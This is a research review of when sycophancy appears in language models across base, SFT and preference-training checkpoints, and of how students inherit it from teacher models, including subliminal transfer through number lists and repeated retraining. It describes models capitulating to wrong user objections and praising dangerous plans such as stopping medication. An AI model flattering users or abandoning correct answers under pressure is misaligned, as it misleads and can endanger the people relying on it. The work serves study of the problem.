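Evaluators should take extra care when the starting checkpoint is a base model, because it may not hold a conversation. In the debate setting, the base models that Hong and colleagues tested tended to repeat the same output from the second turn to the fifth, even with example dialogues in the prompt. Yang and colleagues had to remove replies in which base models invented new questions. If evaluators add example dialogues, they should give them to every model and include equal numbers of sycophantic and independent replies.

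Confidence intervals should come from resampling questions, keeping all the replies to each question together. Because the models answer the same questions, there should also be an interval for the difference between their scores. A flip rate of 20% has a margin of roughly ±8 points with 100 questions and ±2.5 points with 1,000. A test of 100 questions could easily miss a 5-point rise from the starting checkpoint to the student.

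The evaluator should also test the version of the teacher that generated the training data. For a hosted model such as GPT-4o, this may require running the tests in the same week the data is collected.

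## Comparing checkpoints to see when sycophancy appears

Testing a finished chatbot measures only the combined effect of all its training. Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at the end of each training stage. Giving every checkpoint the same test shows at which stage the score changed. This identifies when a behaviour appeared fairly well, but explains why less well, because developers usually change the training text, its writers, the prompt format and the training method all at once between two checkpoints.

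### An early dispute over base models

Perez and colleagues (2022) tested whether Anthropic models with varying amounts of RLHF, including none, gave answers that matched a user's stated opinion. The amount of RLHF made little difference. Large models strongly favored matching answers even without RLHF.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist found this odd, because a base model has no information about the character labelled "Assistant" in the prompt and so no obvious reason to predict that this character shares the user's views. In *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist reran one of the tests on OpenAI's models. The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and davinci-002 53.5%, where 50% is neutral. A reader noticed that the prompts lacked the words "I believe the best answer is", which the original test had included. Adding them changed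 the rates to 56.7% for davinci and 52.6% for davinci-002.

Some of OpenAI's fine-tuned models did agree with users. In an earlier run on questions about language-technology research, nostalgebraist measured 95% agreement for text-davinci-002 and 93% for text-davinci-003, though only text-davinci-003 had gone through reinforcement learning. Text-davinci-001 scored 60%, even though OpenAI had fine-tuned it with the same type of supervised method as text-davinci-002. Supervised training could evidently produce strong agreement or only a little, and nostalgebraist guessed that text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 had learned from different human feedback data.

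A commenter proposed an explanation for the gap between the companies. In earlier work, before starting RLHF, Anthropic had trained the base model to imitate its own behaviour under a prompt containing 14 conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. If the "zero RLHF" model had been trained this way, its agreeableness might have come from the prompted assistant's text. But when asked, Ethan Perez, the lead author, replied that the paper had not used this step. By his account, then, the explanation is wrong, and nobody in the discussion found a better one.

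The commenter's worry applies to newer models. Yang and colleagues gave the research questions to three recent base models, which sided with the user 67 to 78% of the time, much more often than OpenAI's older ones. Differences in method may explain some of this gap, since Yang and colleagues had a judge grade written replies and discarded unclear ones. But one of the three, the OLMo 3 base model, was also trained on a good deal of assistant text. Before releasing it, its developers added a "mid-training" stage on selected data, including reasoning written by Gemini and by QwQ, a model from the Qwen family, and another chatbot's SFT data converted to plain text. Nobody has tested whether this material made the model more agreeable, but its presence means that a high score at the base checkpoint can't be attributed to human internet text alone.

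### Three open model families

Yang and colleagues (November 2026) tested every main checkpoint of three model families with public training recipes. SmolLM3, from Hugging Face, has 3 billion parameters. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute also built Tülu 3 by training Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model as an assistant. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 went through DPO, and SmolLM3 went through a closely related method called APO.

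The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies. For SycEval, this is the percentage of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones after a rebuttal. The opinion score averages agreement with users on philosophy, politics and language-technology research. The ELEPHANT score averages four measures of validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
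|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
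| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained model. Preference training raised the score in four cases, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four, and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was about +0.3 points. Yang and colleagues base their argument against preference training on these figures.

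The 92% figure is the ratio of Tülu 3's opinion score after SFT (84.8) to its score after DPO (92.0). It overstates SFT's contribution because it includes agreement already present in the base model. Measured from the neutral point of 50%, the SFT checkpoint had 83% of the DPO checkpoint's excess agreement. SFT accounted for 12.7 of the 19.9 points gained between the base checkpoint and the end of DPO, or 64%. On philosophy questions, agreement rose only from 75.9% to 77.2% during SFT, then to 90.4% during DPO.

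The timing also differs across the three tests. On SycEval, all three SFT checkpoints scored lower than their base models. On ELEPHANT, SFT produced by far the largest rise, between 27 and 35 points. On opinions, OLMo 3's biggest jump came in the final stage, reinforcement learning after DPO, when agreement rose from 81.8% to 93.5%. Yang and colleagues could not trace that jump to particular data because the developers released only the prompts and rewards for that stage, not the model's responses.

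The apparent effect of SFT on SmolLM3 depends on which earlier checkpoint is used for comparison. The model's SycEval score fell from 65.9% in the base model to 24.5% after mid-training, then rose to 53.4% after SFT. SFT therefore seems to have lowered capitulation by 12.5 points when compared with the base model, but it raised capitulation by 28.9 points from the mid-trained checkpoint. The second comparison is a better measure of the SFT data's effect, although the mid-trained model is hard to compare with the others because it tended to write its reasoning into its answers.

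On opinions, SmolLM3's agreement rose from 71.4% to 96.1% during the same mid-training stage, higher than at any later checkpoint. That stage used reasoning traces, and the name of one of the two datasets indicates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wrote its responses. Researchers who looked for inheritance only from SFT onward would miss this rise. For the last step in the SmolLM3 row, the developers averaged the weights of the preference-trained model with those of a copy specialised in long documents, without any further training.

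The base models' scores on ELEPHANT are not very reliable because many of their replies rambled or broke off into invented conversations. Yang and colleagues kept only the coherent replies, which made up between 15% and 48% of the total depending on the model and question set. For OLMo 3, the score rises by 31 points at SFT with this filter and 47 without it. Some of that rise may come from the model learning to give advice at all. Still, the SFT checkpoint validated 84% of the people asking for advice, while human respondents validated 19%.

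OLMo 3's ELEPHANT average rose by 4 points at DPO, but the individual measures moved in different directions. Validation of Reddit posters whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong rose from 74.0% to 87.6%, while acceptance of those posters' framing, which the average leaves out, fell from 87.7% to 70.5%. After DPO, the model was more sympathetic to these posters but also questioned their framing more often. Since framing is the measure closest to stance agreement, saying that DPO made OLMo 3 more agreeable across the board would be misleading.

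ELEPHANT's paired test, in which the model judges the same quarrel from each side, does not show when sycophancy appears in these families. The base models gave nearly the same verdict whatever the post. OLMo 3's base model cleared 99.7% of the posters who were in the wrong, and SmolLM3's cleared 0.2%. Tülu 3 cleared 95.2% after SFT and 99.1% after DPO, which could be sycophancy or just a tendency to answer "not at fault". None of the three benchmarks measures praise separately, so these results provide little evidence about when models learn to flatter.

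### Which datasets activate a sycophancy direction

Yang and colleagues also looked for the training data responsible for sycophancy. Using 450 opinion questions, they extracted a direction for agreeing with the user from each final model by subtracting average activations, as Vennemeyer and colleagues did. They then ran samples of the training data through the model and measured how far each response lay along that direction, setting zero at the average across all the samples.

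| Family | Average SFT response | Average preferred response | SFT examples seen per preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | +0.025 | +0.025 | 43 |
| OLMo 3 | +0.052 | +0.066 | 17 |
| Tülu 3 | +0.014 | +0.001 | 7 |

SFT and preference data scored about the same per response, except that preference data scored somewhat higher in OLMo 3 and SFT data scored somewhat higher in Tülu 3. But the models saw far more SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during SFT.

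The direction probably doesn't measure sycophancy alone. The highest-scoring dataset for OLMo 3 consists of school-level maths problems about invented people. In a typical example, a beef farmer called Mr. Johnson doubts a news report about the weight of cattle and decides to weigh his own herd. The response works out the average without being ingratiating. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring examples tend to mention named individuals and use words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may partly track a cheerful or personal style.

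Adding the direction to the activations also had uneven effects on sycophancy. On 20 test prompts, it raised a judge's sycophancy rating from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3. For OLMo 3, at the layer used to score the datasets, the rating went from 27.2 to 28.0, which is within the noise. The dataset ranking is therefore least trustworthy for OLMo 3, where maths problems ranked highest. For Tülu 3, the rankings made with the base model's direction and the final model's direction were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.18).

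Counting examples also treats preference pairs as text to imitate, but DPO trains on the difference between the two responses. In all three families, the chosen responses lay further along the direction than the rejected ones. Preference training may therefore push a model towards sycophancy even if the preference data is, on average, no more sycophantic than the SFT data. The benchmark scores are better evidence about the role of SFT than this analysis.

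### Deference to a claim and capitulation have different histories

Yao and colleagues (October 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They compared models at equal firmness, meaning on answers the models favoured by similar margins. Only OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 have separate SFT and DPO checkpoints. For the other three lineages, they compared a base model with a released assistant, so they couldn't tell which stage in between made the difference.

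Their first finding is that every base model moved towards an option that someone in the prompt had endorsed before the model answered. The models gave more weight to some speakers than to others. For instance, a professor's statement generally counted for more than that of a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues picked ten such comparisons and tested them across four question sets, and found that they pointed the same way in a base model and its released descendants in 196 of 200 cases.

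Later training mostly changed the strength of these effects. In the base models, the effects of the strongest and weakest suggestions differed by only one or two units of log-odds. That gap was several times wider in the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but not in the assistants built on Llama 3.1, including Tülu 3. Stance agreement on factual questions therefore begins before any assistant training, and some training recipes then amplify it.

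Capitulation develops differently during training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could measure mostly kept their answers, giving up a fifth or fewer at nearly every level of firmness. (The OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter, so they excluded it.) The released assistants gave up more than half of their weakly held answers and between 6 and 52% of their firmest. This behaviour was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint capitulated the most, and DPO reduced capitulation. In OLMo 2, capitulation grew at SFT, at DPO and in the final stage.

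Base models probably scored high on SycEval in the study by Yang and colleagues because SycEval's rebuttals always put forward a particular wrong answer. Yao and colleagues tried this too, with a user who replied "I think the answer is B", and the Llama 3.1 base model switched on about half the questions however firmly it had held its answer. In SycEval, the same base model switched in 59% of cases. The two studies therefore broadly agree that this model tends to keep its answer after a bare objection but often switches when the user suggests an alternative.

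However, on one question set with only two options, the base models also gave way to bare objections. Yao and colleagues cite another group's finding that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandon about half their answers after a bare challenge. Base models have no established way of holding a conversation, and the studies used different methods to simulate one, so their capitulation rates are less reliable than those of later checkpoints.

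### Why two studies of OLMo 3 disagree

The studies disagree most about the DPO stage of OLMo 3, and reading only one of them would give the wrong idea of its effect. Blank and colleagues found that the flip rate rose from 12.5% to 31.6% during DPO, which they attribute to the models that wrote the preference data. Yang and colleagues tested the same two checkpoints with SycEval and found that the rate rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%.

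The two tests differ in almost every way. Blank and colleagues used easy multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly, and allowed ten tokens for the second reply. SycEval used open-ended questions, half about school maths and half about medicine, and allowed 756 tokens. It tested each checkpoint on the questions that checkpoint had answered correctly. The objections also differed, and the appendices of both papers describe them in enough detail to look for the cause there.

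| Share of correct answers that became wrong | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 3** | | | |
| Blank and colleagues, no alternative named | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Blank and colleagues, wrong option named | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| SycEval, maths | 46.9% | 53.5% | 60.6% |
| SycEval, medicine | 86.7% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| **Tülu 3** | | | |
| Blank and colleagues, no alternative named | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
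| Blank and colleagues, wrong option named | 71.4% | 61.2% | 65.7% |
| SycEval, both subjects | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

The first two rows nearly resolve the conflict by themselves. They use the same questions, checkpoints and limit on replies, and differ only in the objections. When the user objects without naming an alternative answer, DPO raises the rate of giving way by 19 points. The increase disappears when the user names one, because the SFT checkpoint already gave way 97.5% of the time and had almost no room to get worse. SycEval's rebuttals always name an answer, so they test a behavior that was already common in OLMo 3 before DPO.

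But the ceiling can't be the whole explanation, since SycEval's maths score started at 46.9% and had plenty of room to rise. It rose by 6.6 points while the medical score fell by 4.5, and neither change is visible in the pooled change of 3.3 points. The pooled change would have a margin of error of about ±2.8 points if every reply were independent, but the true margin is probably wider because each question appears with up to eight rebuttals.

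Half of SycEval's rebuttals appear before the question in a fresh conversation, as a statement that a particular answer is correct. The model has no earlier answer to abandon, so these cases measure stance agreement. If DPO had raised capitulation by 19 points and left stance agreement unchanged, the pooled score would have risen by about 9.5 points. Pooling the two behaviours could therefore hide half of the effect, but not most of it.

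Reply length may also contribute. A model with 756 tokens can redo a maths problem and find that the user's number is wrong, which might explain why OLMo 3 gave in so much less on maths than on medicine. It's hard to predict how reply length would affect the change at DPO. Lee found that Qwen3-4B flipped more often when it was allowed more tokens, and nobody has published the same comparison for the two OLMo 3 checkpoints. The effect of using different questions is equally hard to assess, because each study used only its own set.

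Scoring cannot explain the rise that Blank and colleagues measured. They left out second replies with no readable answer, which rose from 1.8% at the SFT checkpoint to 6.1% at the DPO checkpoint across all 17 of their objection wordings. Even if every unreadable reply came from the 11 wordings that name no alternative, and all of those at SFT were flips while none at DPO were, the flip rate would still have nearly doubled, from about 15% to about 29%. SycEval's judge is harder to check because it had to decide whether long medical answers were right.

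The studies agree on Tülu 3. Its sycophancy rate fell at DPO on SycEval and with both kinds of objection used by Blank and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues also saw a decline. The studies therefore disagree only about OLMo 3, whose preference data had the unusual origin that Blank and colleagues blame. To test whether the type of objection explains the disagreement, researchers could simply give both OLMo 3 checkpoints the SycEval maths questions again, with rebuttals that name no answer. If it does, the rise at DPO should be much larger than 6.6 points.

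### Who wrote the SFT data

If SFT contributes so much, it matters whose writing the models imitated. Frontier models wrote much of the SFT data, but Yang and colleagues could not measure those models' influence because the companies that make them don't publish their training recipes.

Many of the writers of Tülu 3's SFT data are known. Its developers used GPT-4o to write most of the "persona" datasets, in which a model invents tasks suited to a described character and then solves them. Four of these datasets together contain about 235,000 of the 939,000 SFT examples. Another 100,000 or so come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. A large Llama 3.1 model wrote a set of maths solutions, and people wrote some of the rest, including the No Robots and OpenAssistant conversations. Tülu 3 came out in November 2024, so GPT-4o wrote its examples months before the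 update that OpenAI withdrew for flattery.

About 16 of the 22 SFT sources that Yang and colleagues list for OLMo 3 correspond to one of Tülu 3's 19. Datasets with the same name may still contain different responses, since developers sometimes have a newer model rewrite the answers in an old dataset. But the two families may have had many of the same teachers, and SmolLM3 also uses at least one of the Tülu 3 persona sets. Sycophancy in all three after SFT is therefore weaker evidence of a general rule than it would be if their training recipes were unrelated.

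The names of five of SmolLM3's SFT datasets suggest that Qwen3-32B generated them. One is a new version of Aya, a multilingual collection that volunteers originally wrote. SmolLM3's preference data includes a set labelled with both Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the same pair of models that generated part of OLMo 3's preference data. Yet SmolLM3's SycEval score fell during preference training. This doesn't show that the pair had no effect, because SycEval always names an alternative and the evaluators had switched off the reasoning mode for which this data was made.

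In one attempt to trace sycophancy back to human preferences, Yang and colleagues scored pairs of human-written Reddit replies along the sycophancy direction. The reply that readers preferred scored higher in about 52% of pairs, which suggests that Reddit voters only slightly favour whatever the direction measures. We can infer little from this about GPT-4o or Qwen3-32B, whose developers used different raters, different rewards and much stronger optimisation.

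### What a rise at SFT can show about inheritance

If sycophancy rises at SFT, the student's own preference training can't have caused that rise, because it hasn't happened yet. OLMo 3 scores 83.9% on ELEPHANT after SFT and 87.9% after DPO, so a developer who changed only the DPO stage would be targeting just the 4-point increase that followed SFT.

But a teacher's raters may still account for the other 83.9, because whatever the student copies from the teacher appears at the student's SFT stage. Yang and colleagues are right that the student's own preference training adds little in most of their comparisons, but checkpoints from the student alone can't show whether preference training matters little to sycophancy in general.

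The size of the rise also doesn't equal the amount inherited, because SFT on any teacher's text teaches a model to hold a conversation and answer as an assistant. Suppose a base model scores 40% on a sycophancy test and reaches 75% after SFT on one teacher's responses. If another teacher's responses to the same prompts would have raised it to 72%, only 3 of the 35 points are inherited, but if they would have raised it only to 45%, 30 points are inherited.

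For the same reason, a fall at SFT doesn't rule out inheritance. OLMo 3's SycEval score dropped from 78.4% to 60.5% at that stage. If a less compliant teacher would have brought it down to 40%, about 20 points of the remaining sycophancy were inherited, even though the checkpoints show only an improvement. Measuring inheritance requires comparing students trained with different teachers, and a series of checkpoints covers only one student.

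Testing the teacher as well would help somewhat. Qwen3-32B is freely available, so an evaluator could compare it with SmolLM3 before and after SFT, measuring stance agreement, praise and capitulation separately. If SmolLM3 moved towards the teacher on all three, and especially if it picked up an unusual combination of them, copying would become the more likely explanation. But the comparison couldn't separate the teacher's influence from that of the prompts and every other writer in the dataset. Only training a second student with a different teacher could do that.

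## Training students on teacher responses alone

The most direct way to measure inheritance is to train two students that differ only in which teacher wrote their training responses. Both start from the same checkpoint and train on the same prompts, but one trains on responses from a more sycophantic teacher and the other on responses from a less sycophantic one. Neither gets preference training afterwards. If the students' sycophancy then differs by more than expected by chance, the choice of teacher caused the difference.

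### Designing a teacher swap

The best starting point is a base model trained on little assistant text. The OLMo 3 base model would be a poor choice because its mid-training data includes assistant text, which would influence both students.

The experimenter can make both teachers from one model. Tang and Yen (2026) did this in *Imprinting* for another trait, readiness to accept harm to people. They trained two opposed versions of Qwen3-32B, had both answer the same questions, and fine-tuned students from other model families on the answers. For sycophancy, two system prompts might be enough to produce the two versions, if the experimenter leaves them out of the students' training data. The experimenter would still need to test each version for stance agreement, praise and capitulation, because Blank and colleagues found that a prompt describing a model as extremely sycophantic barely changed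 its flip rate.

Using two different released models as teachers would answer the more practical question of which teacher a developer should pick. But released models also differ in the accuracy, length and tone of their responses, and any of these might affect the student's sycophancy. The effect would still count as inheritance, because the teacher caused it, but the teacher's own sycophancy might not be the reason for it.

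Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly, so that neither student learned from worse answers. In a sycophancy experiment, the same filter would remove responses in which the teacher agrees with a user's false claim, such as that 18 − 12 is 5. The experimenter could filter only the neutral questions, or train one set of students with the full filter and another without it. The difference between the two sets would show how much of the inherited sycophancy depends on visibly sycophantic answers.

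Prompts with pushback raise another problem, because two teachers may give different first answers and so face different objections. One solution is to give both the same correct first answer and the same objection, and have each write only the next reply.

The experimenter should also train several students per teacher, each with a different random seed (the number that sets the order of the training examples and other chance details), and test the three behaviours separately.

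### The inheritance slope

The inheritance slope is the difference between the students divided by the difference between their teachers:

slope = (student A − student B) / (teacher A − teacher B)

Suppose teacher A flips on 40% of questions and teacher B on 10%, and their students flip on 26% and 14%. The slope of student flip rate against teacher flip rate is 12 / 30, or 0.4. If the slope holds across the range, a developer who switches to a teacher with a flip rate 10 points lower can expect the student's rate to fall by about 4 points.

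If each model answers 1,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between the students is

√(0.26 × 0.74 / 1,000 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 1,000) ≈ 1.8 points

The difference is therefore 12 points with a 95% margin of about ±3.5. The teachers' rates are also estimates, and including their error gives a slope of 0.4 ± 0.12. This calculation treats the models' results as independent, but all four models answer the same questions, which usually makes the margin somewhat smaller.

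Variation between training runs can matter more than the number of questions, and asking each student more questions wouldn't remove it. Suppose students trained on identical text with different seeds have flip rates with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one student per teacher, the slope's margin of error grows to about ±0.30, so a slope of 0.4 is barely distinguishable from one of 0.1. With five students per teacher, the margin shrinks to about ±0.18.

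A slope of 0 means the choice of teacher made no difference, and a slope of 1 means the students ended up as far apart as their teachers. On prompts like those in the training data, the slope should approach 1 with enough training, because SFT moves each student towards its teacher's rate. On unfamiliar prompts, the slope could take any value, including a negative one.

The slope doesn't measure how sycophantic the students would have been regardless of their teacher. In this example, students at 60% and 48% would also give a slope of 0.4, although most of their sycophancy might come from pretraining or the prompts. The slope may also change along the range, so a third teacher at about 25% would be a useful check. Tests on which nearly every model gives in are unsuitable because the students' scores can't differ much.

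### The nearest published sycophancy experiment

No known published study swaps teachers to measure sycophancy in students trained on ordinary responses, though one may exist. The closest is an experiment in *Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025), in which the teachers wrote only lists of random numbers.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, until it agreed with or validated users' false statements more than 90% of the time. This teacher then generated lists of 20 numbers. Each student started as a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned to correct users, and was then trained on between 100 and 8,000 of the lists. Control students were trained on lists from the original GPT-2. After about 250 lists from the sycophantic teacher, the student's sycophancy rate had risen by more than 50 percentage points, to roughly 94%.

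If this result is right, the student became as sycophantic as its teacher even though its training data contained no flattery. But the scoring is weak, because Vir and Bhatnagar used a small text-similarity model, which can easily fail to distinguish "you're right about that" from "you're not right about that". The students trained on the sycophantic teacher's lists also got worse at truthfulness, reasoning and coherence, so some replies may have been too garbled to classify. The experiment needs repeating on a larger model, with a judge that can tell whether a reply agrees.

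For comparison, the teachers in Tang and Yen's study of harm differed by 31.4 points on the main test. The two most affected pairs of students differed by 27.7 and 23.5 points, which gives slopes of 0.88 and 0.75. Copying a teacher's responses can evidently preserve most of a difference between teachers, at least for one trait and some students.

### Copying the preferred responses in OLMo 3's data

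While studying DPO, Blank and colleagues trained one arm of a possible teacher-swap experiment. They fine-tuned the OLMo 3 SFT checkpoint on only the chosen responses from OLMo 3's preference data. This gave them a student trained only to imitate, which they could compare with the official DPO model.

| Model | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| OLMo 3 after SFT | 12.5% |
| The same model after further SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |
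| The official model after DPO | 31.6% |

Imitation raised the flip rate by 8.8 points, or 46% of the 19.1-point increase from DPO. The rise is too large to be explained by the sample of questions, and all of the second replies contained a readable answer. But the result comes from a single training run, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

The student's flip rate also ended well above the 13.6% of Qwen3-32B, the teacher that wrote nearly half of the chosen responses. If the student had simply moved towards that rate, its own would have risen by about 1 point. Most of the other chosen responses came from the pool that GPT-4.1 judged, and some of those models may capitulate far more. Alternatively, polished, obliging responses may make a student more compliant in general, whoever wrote them. That would be independent acquisition, and testing a single mix of teachers can't distinguish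 it from inheritance.

Other models probably wrote much of the SFT data used to train OLMo 3's starting checkpoint, so some of its initial 12.5% may be inherited, and the 8.8 points measure only what more teacher text added. A base model trained on the same responses might change by more or less.

A second arm would be easy to add, because the preference data also contains answers by Qwen3-0.6B to about half of the prompts. An experimenter could train one student on those answers and another on Qwen3-32B's answers to the same prompts. But these teachers' flip rates are only 13 points apart, so an error of ±3.5 points in the difference between the students would become an error of about ±0.27 in the slope. Qwen3-0.6B is also far less accurate than Qwen3-32B, scoring 41.6% on MMLU against 79.4%.

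Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B would make a better pair. Their flip rates were 38 points apart (44.9% and 6.7%), but their MMLU scores were similar (63.8% and 67.2%). With that gap in flip rates, the same sampling error would contribute only about ±0.09 to the slope. Blank and colleagues already generated answers from both models to the same prompts for their DPO experiments, so the main remaining step is to fine-tune students on each set.

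### Training on openly sycophantic text

Supervised training can increase or decrease sycophancy without any preference training. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that instruction tuning, an early form of SFT on tasks written as instructions, made Google's PaLM models agree more with users' opinions. Brief further training on examples designed to make the models ignore users' opinions reduced that agreement.

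A small number of examples can make a model sycophantic when every example is sycophantic. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of gushing replies. In one example, a user has decided to replace all their books with rocks, and the assistant calls it a genius move. A judge model scored each fine-tuned model's sycophancy from 1 to 100. Models without this fine-tuning scored about 20. In calibration runs, 14 examples were enough to raise the score above 20, and 18 were enough to raise it above 80.

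These numbers show how quickly a model can adopt the behaviour when all of its training data displays it. The effect could be much weaker if the same 18 examples were scattered among thousands that don't display it, as they might be in ordinary teacher text. The numbers also don't give an inheritance slope, because nobody compared two teachers on the same prompts.

Work on persona vectors, which are activation directions for traits such as sycophancy, offers a way to estimate the effect of a response before training. In *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), the researchers describe a score that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025:

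score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, x is the prompt, y is the response in the training data, and y′ is the response the student would have written. For each response, a gives the student's activations. The score is high when the training response lies further along the sycophancy direction than the student's own response.

This suggests that the same teacher will affect students differently. A mildly flattering response should make a blunt student more flattering and a gushing student less so, and should have little effect on a student that would have written something similar. A teacher's sycophancy score alone therefore isn't enough to predict whether a particular student will become more sycophantic.

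Kowal and colleagues tested this score and several alternatives on models trained with data that was half sound and half flawed, where the flawed half included bad medical advice, insecure code and school maths mistakes. Removing the examples with the highest sycophancy scores generally lowered the model's sycophancy, and training only on those examples raised it. The scores that needed less compute were less reliable when the training data looked nothing like the test, as with maths mistakes. A student can apparently become more sycophantic by training on text with quite different faults, so an experimenter can't rule out inheritance just because the teacher's responses contain no flattery.

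### Repeated retraining

Developers sometimes train new models on text from models that were trained on model-written text. If each generation starts from the same base model and the slope stays at 0.4, a 30-point difference between two original teachers would shrink to 12 points in their students, 4.8 in the next generation and 1.9 in the one after. The difference would stay at 30 points if the slope were 1 and grow if it were higher.

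Roe and colleagues tested what happens over several generations. They first made a sycophantic model from a small set of examples, as described above. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the sycophantic model's answers to open-ended requests for advice. The new model wrote the next training set, and so on, so only text passed from one generation to the next.

The test consisted of 12 prompts, including one from a user planning to give up water and drink only beer. The judge's score mixes praise with endorsement of bad plans, which is close to stance agreement. It doesn't measure capitulation, because no user pushes back. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplified if its score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points above the first sycophantic model's score.

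Across the traits studied, students in most runs kept the trait at about the same level or lost it. Sycophancy did grow in a few settings with Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B. In those runs, the replies stayed fluent while praising plans to stop medication or replace surgery with essential oils. By contrast, a model trained to express hopelessness degenerated into repeating itself when that trait grew.

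The growth in sycophancy was hard to reproduce. The researchers repeated four settings in which it had occurred, ten times each with new random seeds, starting from the same sycophantic model. Sycophancy grew again in 5 of the 40 runs, all in one setting. When they also retrained the initial sycophantic model, sycophancy grew in none of 40 runs.

That zero offers little reassurance because the original training sets were so small that a retrained first model often failed to become sycophantic, leaving later generations with little to copy or amplify. The 5 in 40 is a better guide to what happens once a sycophantic teacher exists. But these experiments used small training sets and a teacher built from the same model as its students, so they may not predict the result of a large distillation run between model families.

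Preference training made traits grow more reliably, although Roe and colleagues tested it only on other traits, such as superstitious optimism. In each round of DPO, the latest model wrote the chosen responses and the original model wrote the rejected ones. The trait often kept growing when each round continued from the previous model's weights, and mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the original model. Continuing from the previous weights wasn't enough, since there was no growth in a similar experiment that trained a model to imitate its own documents. This fits the difference between SFT, where the training text sets a ceiling, and DPO, where it doesn't.

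### What early imitators of ChatGPT learned

The idea that students copy a teacher's manner more easily than its ability dates to at least 2023, when developers were training small models on ChatGPT's responses and reporting that they were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had shared online.

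Crowdworkers judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. More specific measurements were less favorable to the imitators. The accuracy figures below are for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The first row shows how often a model uses a list when ChatGPT does. ChatGPT's own figure, in the last column, comes from comparing two of its answers.

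| Measure | LLaMA | LLaMA after imitation | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes in an authoritative tone | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Factual accuracy | 20% | 15% | 31% |

The imitator picked up ChatGPT's confidence but became less accurate. More imitation data brought the style closer to ChatGPT's but didn't close the gap in accuracy. The students also learned to avoid toxic language as ChatGPT did, so they copied more than layout and tone.

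Fine-tuning the same LLaMA on 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples in the style of Natural Questions did improve its accuracy on that test, to 27%. Models learned ChatGPT's style from whatever conversations people had shared, but their factual accuracy improved only when the training set covered the kind of question being tested.

Newer results contradict the pessimism about ability. Tang and Yen trained much newer students on worked answers to science questions, and all the students trained on Qwen3-32B's answers improved on exam questions they hadn't seen. However, students still pick up style easily. In an experiment in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026), a teacher was told to answer only in Spanish, and students trained on its responses to science questions began answering in Spanish too. The only combination that avoided this had the student write its own answers and used a loss called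 reverse KL to compare the student's probabilities with the teacher's.

### Why praise may copy more readily than capitulation

These results suggest that students should inherit praise more easily than capitulation when few training prompts contain pushback. This is an inference from how SFT works and from experiments on other behaviours, since none of the studies above measured both slopes.

A teacher can praise a user in the first reply of almost any conversation, but it can capitulate only after pushback. Suppose two teachers respond to the same 100,000 prompts. Users share their own work or plans in 20,000 of them and dispute a correct answer in 500. One teacher overpraises and capitulates at 40% of the opportunities, and the other at 10%. Their datasets differ by 6,000 cases of overpraise but only 150 of capitulation. If a dataset contains only single questions and answers, it has no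 examples of capitulation, and the student can learn the behaviour only by generalising from something else.

Whether a student inherits sycophancy may also depend on the form it takes. Praise often uses stock phrases that fit many conversations, so a student can learn them like any other part of the teacher's style. But a student can copy a teacher's pattern of capitulation only by learning which objections make the teacher give in.

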